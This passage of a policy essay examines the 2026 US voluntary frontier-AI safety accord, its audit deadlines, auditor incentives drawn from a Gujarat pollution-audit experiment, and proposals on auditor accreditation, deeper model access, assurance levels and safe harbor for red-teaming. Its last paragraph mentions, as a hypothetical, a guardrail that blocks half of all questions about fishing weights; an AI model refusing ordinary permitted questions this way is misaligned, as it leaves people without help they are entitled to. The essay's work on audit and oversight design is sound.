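In the United States, the main commitment is voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026) summarized the terms more bluntly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saying that the companies should police themselves.

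The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the White House then published:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
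| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards in place. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. Each company also has its own internal standards, so six companies could pass their audits with six different levels of safety. As with DoubleVerify's accreditation, a company could pass by following its own method.

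Stan notes that the audits themselves have no deadline. The commitment to hire an auditor also doesn't specify who qualifies, what the auditor may inspect or whether the results will be public. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors under the DSA, but that law sets rules for access and publication. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. If the board gets the power to approve auditors, it could settle some of these questions.

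### Who checks the auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the environmental regulator there. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported false readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditor, paid it a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team repeat some of its measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

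The six AI companies could copy most of this by paying into a common fund and letting a government body choose the auditor. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can evaluate the most advanced models and some of those firms already work for one of the six. Repeat checks would be easier. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tests and reports 20 of them wrongly. If a second team repeats 20 tests chosen at random, it has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the wrong results.

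Pollution is easier to measure than a model's safety, so the results may not fully carry over to AI audits. An honest auditor who doesn't know how to look for a dangerous capability can still miss it. Auditors need skill and access as well as independence, and the strongest proposals include all three.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposed a national incident reporting system and a body to oversee and accredit AI auditors. The body would resemble the public board that has inspected financial auditors in the United States since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. But accreditation could reduce the supply of AI auditors, which is already too small.

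Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only question a model and read its answers will miss faults they could find by examining its internal workings, its training data and the developer's records. AI companies reasonably worry about leaks, because a stolen model can't be recalled. To reduce that risk, an auditor could work on the company's premises or through a secured connection. The Concentrix check of the US child abuse hash list shows that full access is possible even when the material is illegal to possess.

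Miles Brundage and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that every audit should state which of four levels of assurance it provides. The lowest would come from a short audit with limited access, while the highest would have to hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. This label would stop companies from presenting a two-week review as proof that a model is safe, much as the Media Rating Council now stops vendors that analyse only text from selling "brand safety".

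Outside researchers with no contract would still be needed, because an appointed auditor examines only what its contract covers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Guardrail vendors could make the same promise. After DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics, a researcher who finds, for example, that a popular guardrail blocks half of all questions about fishing weights has reason to want that promise in writing before publishing.
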